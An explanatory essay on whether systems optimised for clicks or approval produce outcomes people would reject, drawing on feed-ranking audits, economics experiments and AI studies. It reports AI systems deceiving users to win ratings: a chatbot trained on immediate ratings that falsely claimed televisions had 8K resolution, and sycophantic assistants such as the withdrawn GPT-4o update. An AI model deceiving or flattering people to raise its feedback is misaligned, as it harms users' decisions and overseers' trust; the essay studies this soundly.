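Suppose a video service gives each video a score, S, that perfectly predicts how strongly people will be drawn to watch it. S is the sum of X, how much viewers would endorse having watched the video, and P, the video's pull for any other reason, such as a cliffhanger.

S = X + P

Suppose also that X and P both average zero and follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to two quantities. The expected endorsed value of a video with score s is then:

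E[X | S = s] = s × (Var(X) + Cov(X, P)) / Var(S)

The variance, Var, measures how spread out a quantity is. The covariance, Cov, is positive if X and P tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Var(S) is always positive, so picking higher scores lowers the expected value of X exactly when Cov(X, P) is below −Var(X).

For example, suppose X has variance 1 and P has variance 4. If their covariance is −1.5, Var(S) is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, and each extra point of score lowers the average endorsed value by 0.5/2 = 0.25. If their covariance is zero, Var(S) is 5, and each extra point raises it by 1/5 = 0.2. The table shows the average endorsed value of the video the service plays.

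| How the service picks a video | Covariance −1.5 | Covariance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0 |
| The highest score out of 10 | −0.54 | 0.69 |
| The highest score out of 1,000 | −1.15 | 1.45 |

A larger catalogue makes the service worse for its viewers in the first case and better in the second. Even in the second case, a service that could pick by X directly would do better, reaching 3.24 with 1,000 videos.

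The harmful case requires a fairly strong conflict between pull and endorsed value. With these variances, the correlation between X and P must be below −0.5. If pull varies less than endorsed value, the covariance can't be negative enough to cause harm, and picking high scores always helps on average. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a deliberate self describes one way this conflict could arise, but whether it does in a given system has to be measured.

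Using the normal distribution also means assuming that score and value are related in the same way for every video. The two might instead agree on nearly every video and differ greatly on a few. Suppose the score equals the endorsed value for 98 videos out of 100, and none of those 98 scores above 10. The other two score 12 but are worth −20. The score then overstates a video's value by only 0.64 on average, but a service that always plays the highest-scoring video will always play one worth −20.

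The two participants in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about AI safety, disagree about whether small errors in a score matter. One argues that an approximate score does no harm if it is roughly right everywhere, and that the danger comes from situations in which it is far off. The other recalls trying to read as many pages as possible each day at 20, and drifting towards lighter books. The page count wasn't wildly wrong about any particular book, but maximising it still led them away from what they cared about. This participant also points out that when people rate a machine's answers, they penalise the misleading ones they catch and reward the ones they miss, so training favours answers that mislead people without their noticing.

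### What Twitter's ranking chose

Social media feeds are the largest systems that rank options by predicted behaviour. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering on it for at least two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

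The table shows how the tweets the algorithm selected differed from the newest ones. Differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the newest tweets varied.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
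| Reader wants to see tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the newest-first feed, so by that measure they preferred the algorithm. When asked, they preferred it only very slightly overall and liked its political tweets less. This resembles the two cases in the video example, because selection helped a little in general but did harm where anger attracts attention.

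The survey asked only whether people wanted to see tweets like the one in front of them. Their answers were probably more considered than clicks, since they weren't scrolling, but they still answered quickly, about twenty times in a row. Nobody told the users that the algorithm's tweets were angrier, showed them where their clicks and answers conflicted, or asked them to think again. The audit therefore found a mismatch between behaviour and stated preference, and people might have revised either one on reflection.

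Milli and colleagues also tested a feed based on people's answers. From the roughly twenty tweets that each person had judged, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. A feed that gives people what they say they want might therefore be more one-sided than one that follows their clicks.

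The researchers had few tweets to choose from, about half of them selected by the algorithm, so the pool may not have included many civil tweets from the other side. In a further variation, they broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. However, it was the researchers who preferred civility, since the readers had rated the tied tweets equally.

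The audit also measured only how people felt immediately after each tweet. Milli and colleagues note that a larger study of Facebook and Instagram (Guess et al., 2023) found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months. If the effect fades quickly, readers may have less to object to than one would infer from the figures for a single tweet.

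### When young adults design a news feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared how people react to posts while scrolling with what they choose when given longer to think. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources than to posts from unreliable ones, but hadn't engaged with reliable sources any more while scrolling.

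In interviews lasting about an hour, 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 built a news feed from 15 posts while explaining their decisions. Most wanted accuracy, a balance of political views, or both. The researchers then showed them the same posts ranked by total engagement. The participants' feeds had less in common with this ranking than randomly ordered feeds did. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement feed, which one called a "war zone".

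This comes closer to reflection than the Twitter survey, because people gave reasons, weighed one value against another and saw the alternative. But each participant built a feed for an invented person they had chosen, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old, rather than for themselves. The researchers did this so that participants wouldn't feel judged on their own habits, but people may choose more wholesome news for a stranger than they would accept for themselves. It is also unsurprising that people preferred a feed they had just spent time building.

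The study can't show how common the conflict is, because it excluded four people whose coins and clicks didn't conflict in the way the researchers were looking for. Four of the 20 participants also produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, reasoning that a company would want to hold people's attention. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. Asking these two what they valued wasn't enough, because they also needed facts about the sources.

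Kim and colleagues reached a more hopeful result than Milli and colleagues on the danger of one-sided feeds. The feeds their participants arranged mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement ranking did. The results may differ because people who arrange a whole feed can see that it is lopsided. When people judge tweets one at a time, they can reject every irritating opponent without deciding to exclude the other side. It may also be easier to recommend opposing views to an imaginary person than to read them oneself.

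### Chatbots that learn from immediate ratings

With a news feed, researchers have no independent measure of whether a post was good for the reader. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, created a setting in which they could check. A shopper needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The shopper's "true utility" is:

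- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if they buy a product without the feature
- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid, if they buy a suitable one

Someone who pays $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 therefore gets 0.8.

During training, a language model played the shoppers and rated the conversations, and no people took part. When the model rated each conversation immediately after it ended, the chatbot's satisfaction scores rose while true utility fell, eventually below zero. By then, the simulated shoppers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

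Liang and colleagues argue that an immediate rating depends on what the rater expects to happen, and that the chatbot can raise those expectations without improving the outcome. They therefore had the simulated shopper rate the chatbot only after making a decision and learning whether the product had the required feature. A false claim no longer raised the rating, because it didn't change what the shopper found on getting the product home. Training the chatbot on these hindsight ratings improved both satisfaction and true utility.

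The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 real people, 100 for each chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement and could return it. Afterwards, all participants rated the chatbot again.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
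| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, even though it served people much better.

The second rating captures part of reflection, because people gave it after learning a relevant fact. This is the clearest evidence in any of these studies that a system can score well on behaviour and still produce outcomes that people reject. But it is an easy case, because the researchers told participants what they needed, and hardly anyone would defend buying a television without it. By contrast, the person who watches videos at 11 p.m. may already know how the next morning will feel, so a hindsight rating might not reveal anything new. The purchases were also imaginary, and the chatbots used small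 language models that are now well behind the best.

### Why people liked conversations that others regretted

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude itself classified the conversations. The researchers were looking for three risks:

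- The user could come away with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed that a stranger was following them.
- The user could adopt Claude's moral judgements in place of their own, for example on whether a partner is "toxic".
- The user could hand over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude had written word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common severe risk, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

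The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three risks, users gave a thumbs up to flagged conversations more often than to conversations in general. A smaller group of conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. In this group, users who had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements gave a thumbs up far less often than average, but those who had adopted false beliefs still did so more often than average.

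The likely explanation is that users gave the ratings at different times. Someone who has just received a confident answer, or a finished message to send to an ex-partner, doesn't yet know how things will turn out, while someone who returns after sending the message may know that it went badly. Sharma and colleagues found users who wrote "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

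Some invented numbers show how both results can hold at once. Suppose 70% of all ratings are positive. Users express regret in 50 of 1,000 flagged conversations and approve of only 20% of those. They approve of 80% of the other 950, so the approval rate for the whole group is 77%. A system that learns from this combined rate will treat flagged conversations as better than average, because the regretted ones are too few to outweigh the rest.

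False beliefs are different because people can hold them without realising they are false. Signs that a user had adopted one included ending relationships because of it and thanking Claude for opening their eyes. Most of these users still held the belief, so they had no reason to give a low rating.

Regret is closer to reflection than a thumbs up is, because the person has seen some of the consequences. But part of the result follows from the method, since the classifier used expressed regret to identify harm, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The ratings also don't show how many of the other users would have objected. Many people may regret a message and never tell Claude, while others may have been glad they sent it. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. They also couldn't see how the same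 users would have rated a different answer.

One of their experiments suggests that training needn't make the problem worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and picked those that scored highest on a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This barely changed the share of risky answers. The reward model therefore didn't favour such answers, though users apparently liked them, and it didn't penalise them either.

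### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's account of what went wrong. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

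OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as accuracy and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Before release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its automatic tests looked good. None of those tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. After seeing how the model behaved, OpenAI changed the model's instructions by Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

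In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The case shows that optimising partly for approval can produce a model that its developer rejects. It is weaker evidence about what users would reject. The early users approved of the model, and OpenAI doesn't report asking them again after they learned about the flattery. User feedback contributed to the decision to withdraw the model, but so did the company's view of how it should behave. Measuring long-term satisfaction wouldn't settle what users would reject either, since constant praise might make them easier to please.

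### Experiments with flattering assistants

In controlled experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a flattering assistant's answers about 9% higher in quality than a more neutral assistant's, and said they were 13% more likely to use the flattering one again for similar questions. They gave these ratings right after reading the answers or talking to the assistant, so the ratings are the kind of feedback that OpenAI regretted relying on.

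Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, many about questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Users of the flattering assistant felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral assistant (an average of 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people, and the assistants didn't differ in their effect on general emotional well-being.

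In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Participants had exchanged only three messages with each assistant, so their choices reflect first impressions.

Together, these two results suggest that many people choose an assistant that slightly reduces their satisfaction with other people. It is still unclear whether they would reject that outcome, because Ibrahim and colleagues didn't tell participants about the effect and ask whether they would still choose the same assistant. Some might accept the small drop, a fifth of a point, in exchange for feeling understood every day. The researchers had also planned their analysis of the drop as exploratory.

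*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports another experiment, in which wanting and liking diverged. Assistants that sought a relationship with the user produced stronger attachment than those that avoided one. Yet users felt less understood and connected over the weeks with all the assistants, and the decline was faster with those that sought a relationship. A company that measured attachment would see success even as the relationship became less rewarding. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, by contrast, users of the flattering assistant felt increasingly understood by it, so the decline isn't inevitable.

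### People who stand by what they chose

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the worry that optimising for behaviour produces outcomes people reject. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest, how much to give to a stranger and which public policies to support. They first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI assistant before making it, while others decided without one.

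The assistant was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people who started on opposite sides shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, when it should have grown if flattery drives people further in the direction they already favour. The gap shrank noticeably in ten of the 30 decisions and grew in only one. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the assistant would push people apart. People who had talked to the assistant were also more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

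Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, so they can still learn from the rest of what the assistant says. When the researchers made the assistant even more sycophantic, the gap shrank less but was still no wider than among people without an assistant. People also found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. In this case, maximising approval would have led a developer away from extreme flattery.

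This is compatible with the finding that most people prefer a flattering assistant to a neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral assistant had an extra step that removed any validating language, while Conlon and Schwardmann started from an ordinary level of flattery and added more. People may like some validation but dislike a lot of it. The studies also involved different decisions, and an assistant has more facts to offer about an investment than about a quarrel with a friend.

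Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves after talking to the assistant, but they gave this rating, like the others, soon afterwards. For decisions without a correct answer, such as how much to give away, a smaller gap between people doesn't show that either side moved towards what it would endorse.

Some users defend flattery even when they know about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy and found that about 10% expressed positive feelings about it and about 9.5% serious concern. One user felt foolish for having trusted it. Another, who identified as a mental health professional, defended ChatGPT's affirming approach. People who post about a topic aren't typical of all users, but these people knew what the system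 was doing, unlike the participants in most of the experiments.

Another user was worried by an article about a woman going through a divorce who had found ChatGPT helpful as a therapist, although it only flattered her and never challenged her. The worry may be justified, but nothing in the woman's own account suggests she rejected the outcome. To find out whether she would reject it on reflection, someone would have to tell her how the flattery might have harmed her, give her time to consider it, and ask her again.

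## Which tests could detect the mismatch

Telling people the facts, giving them time and asking them again is too slow to do for every choice, so economists look for quicker signs that a choice doesn't serve the person who made it. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It defines a choice as "improvable" if a planner would have chosen differently given the same information as the person, full knowledge of what the person cares about and perfect powers of calculation. The paper avoids the word "mistake" because a shortcut that saves effort can be sensible even if it sometimes leads to a worse option.

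On reflection, people may also reject a choice that they couldn't have improved with the information they had. For example, someone who picks a film for its good reviews and finds it dull may wish they had chosen another. The three methods therefore test for only part of the mismatch between a fitted utility function and what people would endorse.

They also can't show that a well-informed person has the wrong priorities. An analyst can show that people who consume sugary drinks overlook the health risks or have false beliefs about them. But Bernheim and colleagues argue that if someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, no further fact can prove them wrong.

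This matters for the two rival accounts of the late nights. In the temptation account, the 11 p.m. choice is the mistake, and in the discipline account, the week-ahead choice is. A person could know every relevant fact under either account.

### Three methods and three verdicts

In the main experiment, 999 Americans each completed 20 tasks. A typical lottery task offered $23 for certain or an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The certain amount was a dollar below the lottery's average in half of these tasks and a dollar above it in the rest, so someone who cared only about the average would take the certain amount half the time. People took it about three quarters of the time. The researchers wanted to know whether this caution over small sums was a real preference or the result of poor decisions.

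They also set tasks that looked like lotteries but involved no risk, because every ticket in a bag paid the same amount. A participant might choose between $23 and 0.8 × $30. The larger amount is the right answer, so the researchers could tell which choices were poor.

- To check understanding, they asked people to fill in a table of each option's chances and prizes. An analyst using this method sets aside choices that come with errors in the table.
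- To measure confidence, they asked people how sure they were of each choice, from 0 to 100. The analyst sets aside choices with low ratings.
- To match patterns, they compared the lotteries with the tasks that had a right answer. If the same pattern appears in both, the analyst treats it as an error in both.

| Method | How often people chose the "safe" option | Verdict on caution |
|---|---|---|
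| Checking understanding | 75% with a correct table, 67% with an incorrect one | No sign that it is an error |
| Measuring confidence | 43% when confidence was below 50, 78% otherwise | The error is being too bold |
| Matching patterns | 64% in tasks without risk, where the right answer was 50% | Caution is the error |

The methods' results differed in the same way for the common ratio effect, the tendency to switch to the riskier option when all the chances shrink by the same factor.

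### Checking whether people understood

Errors in the table were a good warning of wrong choices. In the tasks without risk, people chose correctly 97% of the time when their table was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. But for about a quarter of the wrong choices, the table had no errors. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that some people did the arithmetic correctly but didn't trust it, and took the option that needed no arithmetic.

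The check probably misses more in the lotteries, where there is more to understand. No single lottery choice is objectively wrong, so the researchers looked at people who chose the lottery over a higher certain amount but chose a lower certain amount over the same lottery. The check missed three quarters of these reversals, although some may have come from people who hardly cared which option they got.

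Adding more questions wouldn't necessarily help. Some people don't care about a lottery's average payout, and a test that requires everyone to know it will flag them.

For the late nights, researchers could ask people how long they expect to watch and how tired they expect to be, then compare the answers with their viewing records and how tired they report being the next day. If people at 11 p.m. expect to watch for half an hour and usually watch for two, their late-night choices rest on a false belief, which favours the week-ahead choice. If people planning a week ahead greatly overestimate how tired they will be, that favours the late-night choice. If they predict well at both times, the test doesn't rule out either account.

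### Asking how confident people are

If people doubt their own choice, that seems like a reason for others to doubt it too. To find out what the doubt meant, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new people why they weren't fully confident in their choices. They offered eight possible reasons, each with an example of someone choosing between two social events.

For the lotteries, people's top-ranked reason for being unsure suggested a poor decision, such as not having understood the options, in only 22% of cases. In 87% of cases, they gave top rank to a reason that didn't suggest one, such as finding the options almost equally good (the percentages overlap because of ties). The most common top reason, given in half of all cases, was that they couldn't know what they would win. This could explain why confidence ratings made risk-taking look like an error, since anyone who picks a lottery is unsure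 of the result. In the tasks without risk, reasons that suggested a poor decision ranked top in 52% of cases, so the same confidence rating means different things in different tasks.

In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) object to this interpretation. In their own research, they ask people how certain they are that an option is their best decision, and think people understand the question. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up for those who said they couldn't know what they would win. Among cases where this was the main reason, 74% of answers were that not knowing the payout made it hard to tell which option they preferred, while 26% were only that they didn't know how much money they would get.

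This is good evidence that people's doubts often concern the decision and not just the chance outcome. It doesn't make low confidence a valid test for poor choices, and Enke and Graeber say they never proposed it as a general one. They describe someone who is unsure how much they dislike risk and makes the best choice they can given that uncertainty. Such a person may report low confidence, but a planner with the same information couldn't do better.

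Enke and Graeber prefer to rely on several signs of a mistake at once. In earlier work with Ryan Oprea, they concluded that hyperbolic discounting of money is a mistake. People who showed more of it were less certain and less consistent when they repeated a choice, and they behaved similarly in matching problems that involved no delay. Making the problems more complex also increased hyperbolic discounting. But the study concerned sums of money at different dates, which are hard to compare. The same signs may miss mistakes in easy decisions, such as when a person readily decides to watch another episode and later regrets it.

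If viewers had low confidence in their choices at 11 p.m. and high confidence in those they made a week ahead, that would slightly favour the temptation account. The opposite pattern would slightly favour the discipline account. Researchers would also have to ask viewers for their reasons, because a viewer may be unsure only about whether the next episode is any good.

### Looking for the same error elsewhere

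Matching patterns could reveal errors that people don't notice. In Bernheim and colleagues' experiment, however, much of the match arose because people confused tasks with and without risk. In 12% of the tasks without risk, people's tables showed that they thought risk was involved. Where the "safe" option paid a plainly stated amount, they chose it in 71% of the tasks they misread this way, but in only 53% of those they recognised as free of risk.

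The researchers then showed another 300 people a notice in a red box saying that these tasks involved no risk. The "safe" share fell to 56%, while caution in real lotteries stayed at 77%. The remaining match seemed to come partly from people's distrust of their own arithmetic, which doesn't show that their caution with lotteries is an error.

Oprea, who had used the method in 2024, argued that inattentive people might take similar shortcuts in both kinds of task. If so, people who paid attention should have been less cautious with real lotteries. But those who passed the comprehension questions were slightly more cautious.

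A matching task for the late nights might award points that appear on the screen either at once or the next day, and pay only for the total. If people at 11 p.m. chose a smaller total because its points appeared sooner, that would support the temptation account. If people planning a week ahead gave up points for an option labelled "sensible", that would support the discipline account. The researchers would still have to show that the same cause affected those people's decisions about whether to go to bed.

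### Why false alarms matter

Suppose 30 of every 100 choices are poor. A test catches 60% of the poor ones and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choices | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Sound choices | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| All choices | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Of the 32 flagged choices, 18 (56%) are poor. A machine that overruled every flagged choice would overrule 14 sound ones and leave 12 poor ones in place. If only 10 choices in 100 were poor, the same test would flag 6 of them and 18 sound ones, so three quarters of the flagged choices would be sound.

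A fairly good test can flag more right choices than wrong ones when wrong choices are rare. In the tasks without risk, the comprehension check caught about 75% of the wrong choices and flagged about 17% of the right ones. But only 11% of all choices were wrong, so about 35% of the flagged choices were wrong.

This result doesn't much trouble Bernheim and colleagues. Someone who misunderstands the options and picks the right one has been lucky, so the choice is still poor evidence of what they want. That is a good reason to leave the choice out of the data used to fit a utility function, but not for a machine to reverse it, since most reversals would make the person worse off.

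They also argue that false alarms are generally worse than misses. When an analyst uses several tests, one may catch a poor choice that another missed, but a sound choice that any of them wrongly flags is lost from the evidence. Excluding a choice only when two tests flag it reduces this loss. If two tests like the one above made independent errors, about 11 of the 30 poor choices and 3 of the 70 sound ones would be flagged by both. Almost 80% of the excluded choices would then be poor, but about 19 poor choices would remain in the evidence.

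### Offering people a way to bind themselves

People who expect to regret a choice may pay to prevent it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. One group could also set daily time limits for each app on their phones. The limits took effect the next day and usually couldn't be overridden immediately. In this group, 89% used the limits without being paid to. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16% less time) on social media, web browsers and YouTube than the control group. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

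A separate treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Their use fell by 39% during the three weeks of payments, and six weeks after the payments ended they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Using an app less now therefore makes it easier to use less later. Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

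The model's estimate of how much phone use was due to self-control problems varied widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people to more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of people had said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A machine that imposed the average reduction on everyone would take away time that many people were happy to spend.

In the model, use counts as a self-control problem if it exceeds what the person would have chosen in advance. The 31% therefore measures how far people depart from their plans, and it shows that they are worse off only if the plans were right. Some other results support the plans, since people with limits reported losing less sleep and using their phones less mindlessly. But their overall well-being rose by 0.04 standard deviations, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

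Demand for commitment can also mislead. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered contracts about gym visits in an experiment with 1,248 people. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. These people can't all have been protecting a single plan from temptation. Some may have chosen carelessly or wanted to please the researchers. Making people more aware of their inconsistency over time reduced demand for the contracts, whereas one might expect demand to rise if people wanted them as a guard against temptation.

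The test can also miss people who would benefit from restricting their own choices. Those who don't foresee their temptation have no reason to pay for a restriction, and Royer (2019) reports that even modest uncertainty about the future can deter those who do foresee it. For example, someone might refuse a night-time screen lock because a friend abroad sometimes calls at midnight.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott and colleagues, 2021) argues that these objections apply less to its experiment. People had to keep choosing the limits for 12 weeks, and 78% kept limits that restricted them until the final weeks. Those who wanted limits also tended to report more signs of addiction. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the demand. However, the surveys guided people towards limits that matched their stated ideals, and the researchers think that offering the limits alone would have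 had less effect.

In *Why Don't We Sleep Enough?* (2022), Avery, Giuntella and Jiao studied behaviour closer to the late-nights example. They paid college students to sleep more, measured their sleep with activity trackers and found some demand for commitment. They concluded that the students were overconfident and only partly aware of their inconsistency over time.

Buying a screen lock in private and leaving it on at 11 p.m. supports the temptation account, while buying it only when researchers are watching and later cancelling it supports the discipline account. Researchers should also offer the opposite device, which keeps the screen available whatever the person asked for in advance. If the same person buys both, as many of the gym-goers in effect did, neither purchase is much evidence for either account.

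### Asking again at another time or in another form

Researchers can also repeat a choice and change only the wording, the audience or the time. A systematic difference in the answers shows that something besides the options affected them. It doesn't show which answer is distorted, and in the lottery experiments many people kept conflicting answers even after seeing the conflict.

Some differences between a person's answers are just noise. Enke and Graeber examined data on 948 choices between a lottery and a certain amount, each of which people made five times in a row. People contradicted themselves more often when a lottery's possible payouts were further apart. Researchers should therefore ask each question several times in the same form, and compare how much answers change between forms with how much they change within one form.

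People whose choices change over time may still have consistent preferences. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), about half of participants chose a healthy snack a week in advance, but only 20% chose one when the time came. Many economists took this as proof of inconsistent preferences, but *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that people with consistent preferences could behave this way if they learn something in between, such as how hungry they are.

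Their numbers also fit the late nights. Suppose that four nights in five are followed by an uneventful day, and video is better by 1. On the fifth night, the person has an early start the next day, and sleep is better by 5. A week ahead, they don't know which kind of night is coming, so sleep is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. They plan to sleep, then watch video on the 80% of nights when it is better. In this case, neither the plan nor the later choice is a mistake, and the temptation and discipline accounts are both wrong.

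Strack and Taubinsky prove that under common assumptions, the choices rule out consistent preferences only if people *always* reverse their earlier ranking of some pair of options. A person who still goes to bed on one night in five doesn't meet this condition. Estimates of present bias also depend heavily on assumptions. In one of their examples, people plan to split work equally between two days but do an average of 45% of it on the first. The same data give a β anywhere from 0.15 (extreme bias towards the present) to 8.17 (extreme bias towards the future), depending on how burdensome the work is and when people learn this. Adding data on who buys commitment contracts doesn't solve the problem.

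In the published version, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that researchers can identify inconsistency if they can price the options in something whose value to the person is constant. Money paid far in the future might qualify. Suppose each unit of value in the example above is worth $1 paid in a year. The person would give up $1 to watch on an ordinary night and $5 to sleep before an early start. The average, $0.20 in favour of sleep, equals the price they would set a week ahead. If the average price at 11 p.m. favoured video instead, changing circumstances couldn't explain the difference.

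That result would still fit both the temptation account and the discipline account. To separate them, researchers could ask people in private at 11 p.m. what they want to do the *following* night. The temptation account predicts sleep, because tomorrow's video isn't immediate. The discipline account predicts video, because nobody is there to impress. But people might also choose sleep to seem disciplined to themselves, so that choice would be weaker evidence than a choice of video.

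### Rating outcomes in hindsight

The shopping chatbots showed that hindsight ratings can reveal harm that immediate ratings miss. When waiting for real consequences would be slow or dangerous, Liang and colleagues have a model simulate them and show them to the person before asking for a rating. In training, this helps even if the simulation contains errors, because the chatbot can't influence those errors. Inaccurate simulations are a bigger problem when testing whether people would endorse an outcome, because people may approve of a future that wouldn't happen.

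The method also assumes that the later judgement is the better one. *Constructive Alignment* describes research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A good rating may therefore result from having made the choice. People may also rate something highly because they still believe a falsehood they learned from it, as some of Claude's users did.

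For the late nights, researchers could ask people to let a coin toss decide on some evenings whether the screen stays on, so that they have no choice of their own to defend. People would rate each evening the next morning and again the following evening, because in the morning they feel the tiredness but the pleasure has passed. Preferring the early nights at both times would favour the temptation account, while preferring the late nights at both times would favour the discipline account. If the two ratings disagreed, someone would have to decide which counted.

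### Reflecting by several routes

All the tests described so far assume that there is a definite answer to what people would endorse on reflection. Researchers can check this by having people reflect in different ways, such as reading figures about lost sleep, talking to a friend or keeping a diary for a month. If these methods lead to different conclusions even though they all give accurate information without pressure, there is no single answer for a utility function to match.

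One person can't take every route with a fresh mind, so researchers would have to assign different people to each, which limits what they can learn about individuals. Suppose 70% of people choose sleep after reading the figures and 40% after keeping a diary. With large enough groups, this means that at least 30% of people would reach different conclusions by the two routes. The share could be as high as 90%, because some people might choose sleep only after reading the figures and others only after keeping a diary.

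Groups that take different routes can also give matching results even when individuals' answers depend on the route. If 60% choose sleep by each route, the share of people whose answer depends on the route could be anywhere from zero to 80%. Researchers could narrow that range by inviting participants back months later to take another route, although participants would remember the earlier one.

If nearly everyone chose sleep by every route, that would favour the temptation account. If nearly everyone chose video, that would favour the discipline account. A person whose answer changed with the route would fit neither, since both accounts assume that one option is really better for them.

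### Testing the fitted function itself

The tests above examine people's choices one at a time. A developer who plans to maximise a fitted utility function needs to know whether people would accept what the function selects. A direct test could work as follows:

1. The researchers fix the function and state in advance what result would count as a failure.
2. A machine searches for the outcomes with the highest scores, searching as hard as it would in real use.
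3. The researchers pair each selected outcome with alternatives, such as what the person would have chosen alone and what a rival function selects.
4. People learn the relevant facts about each outcome and experience it where possible, without knowing which one the function prefers.
5. They rank the outcomes, then rank them again weeks later.
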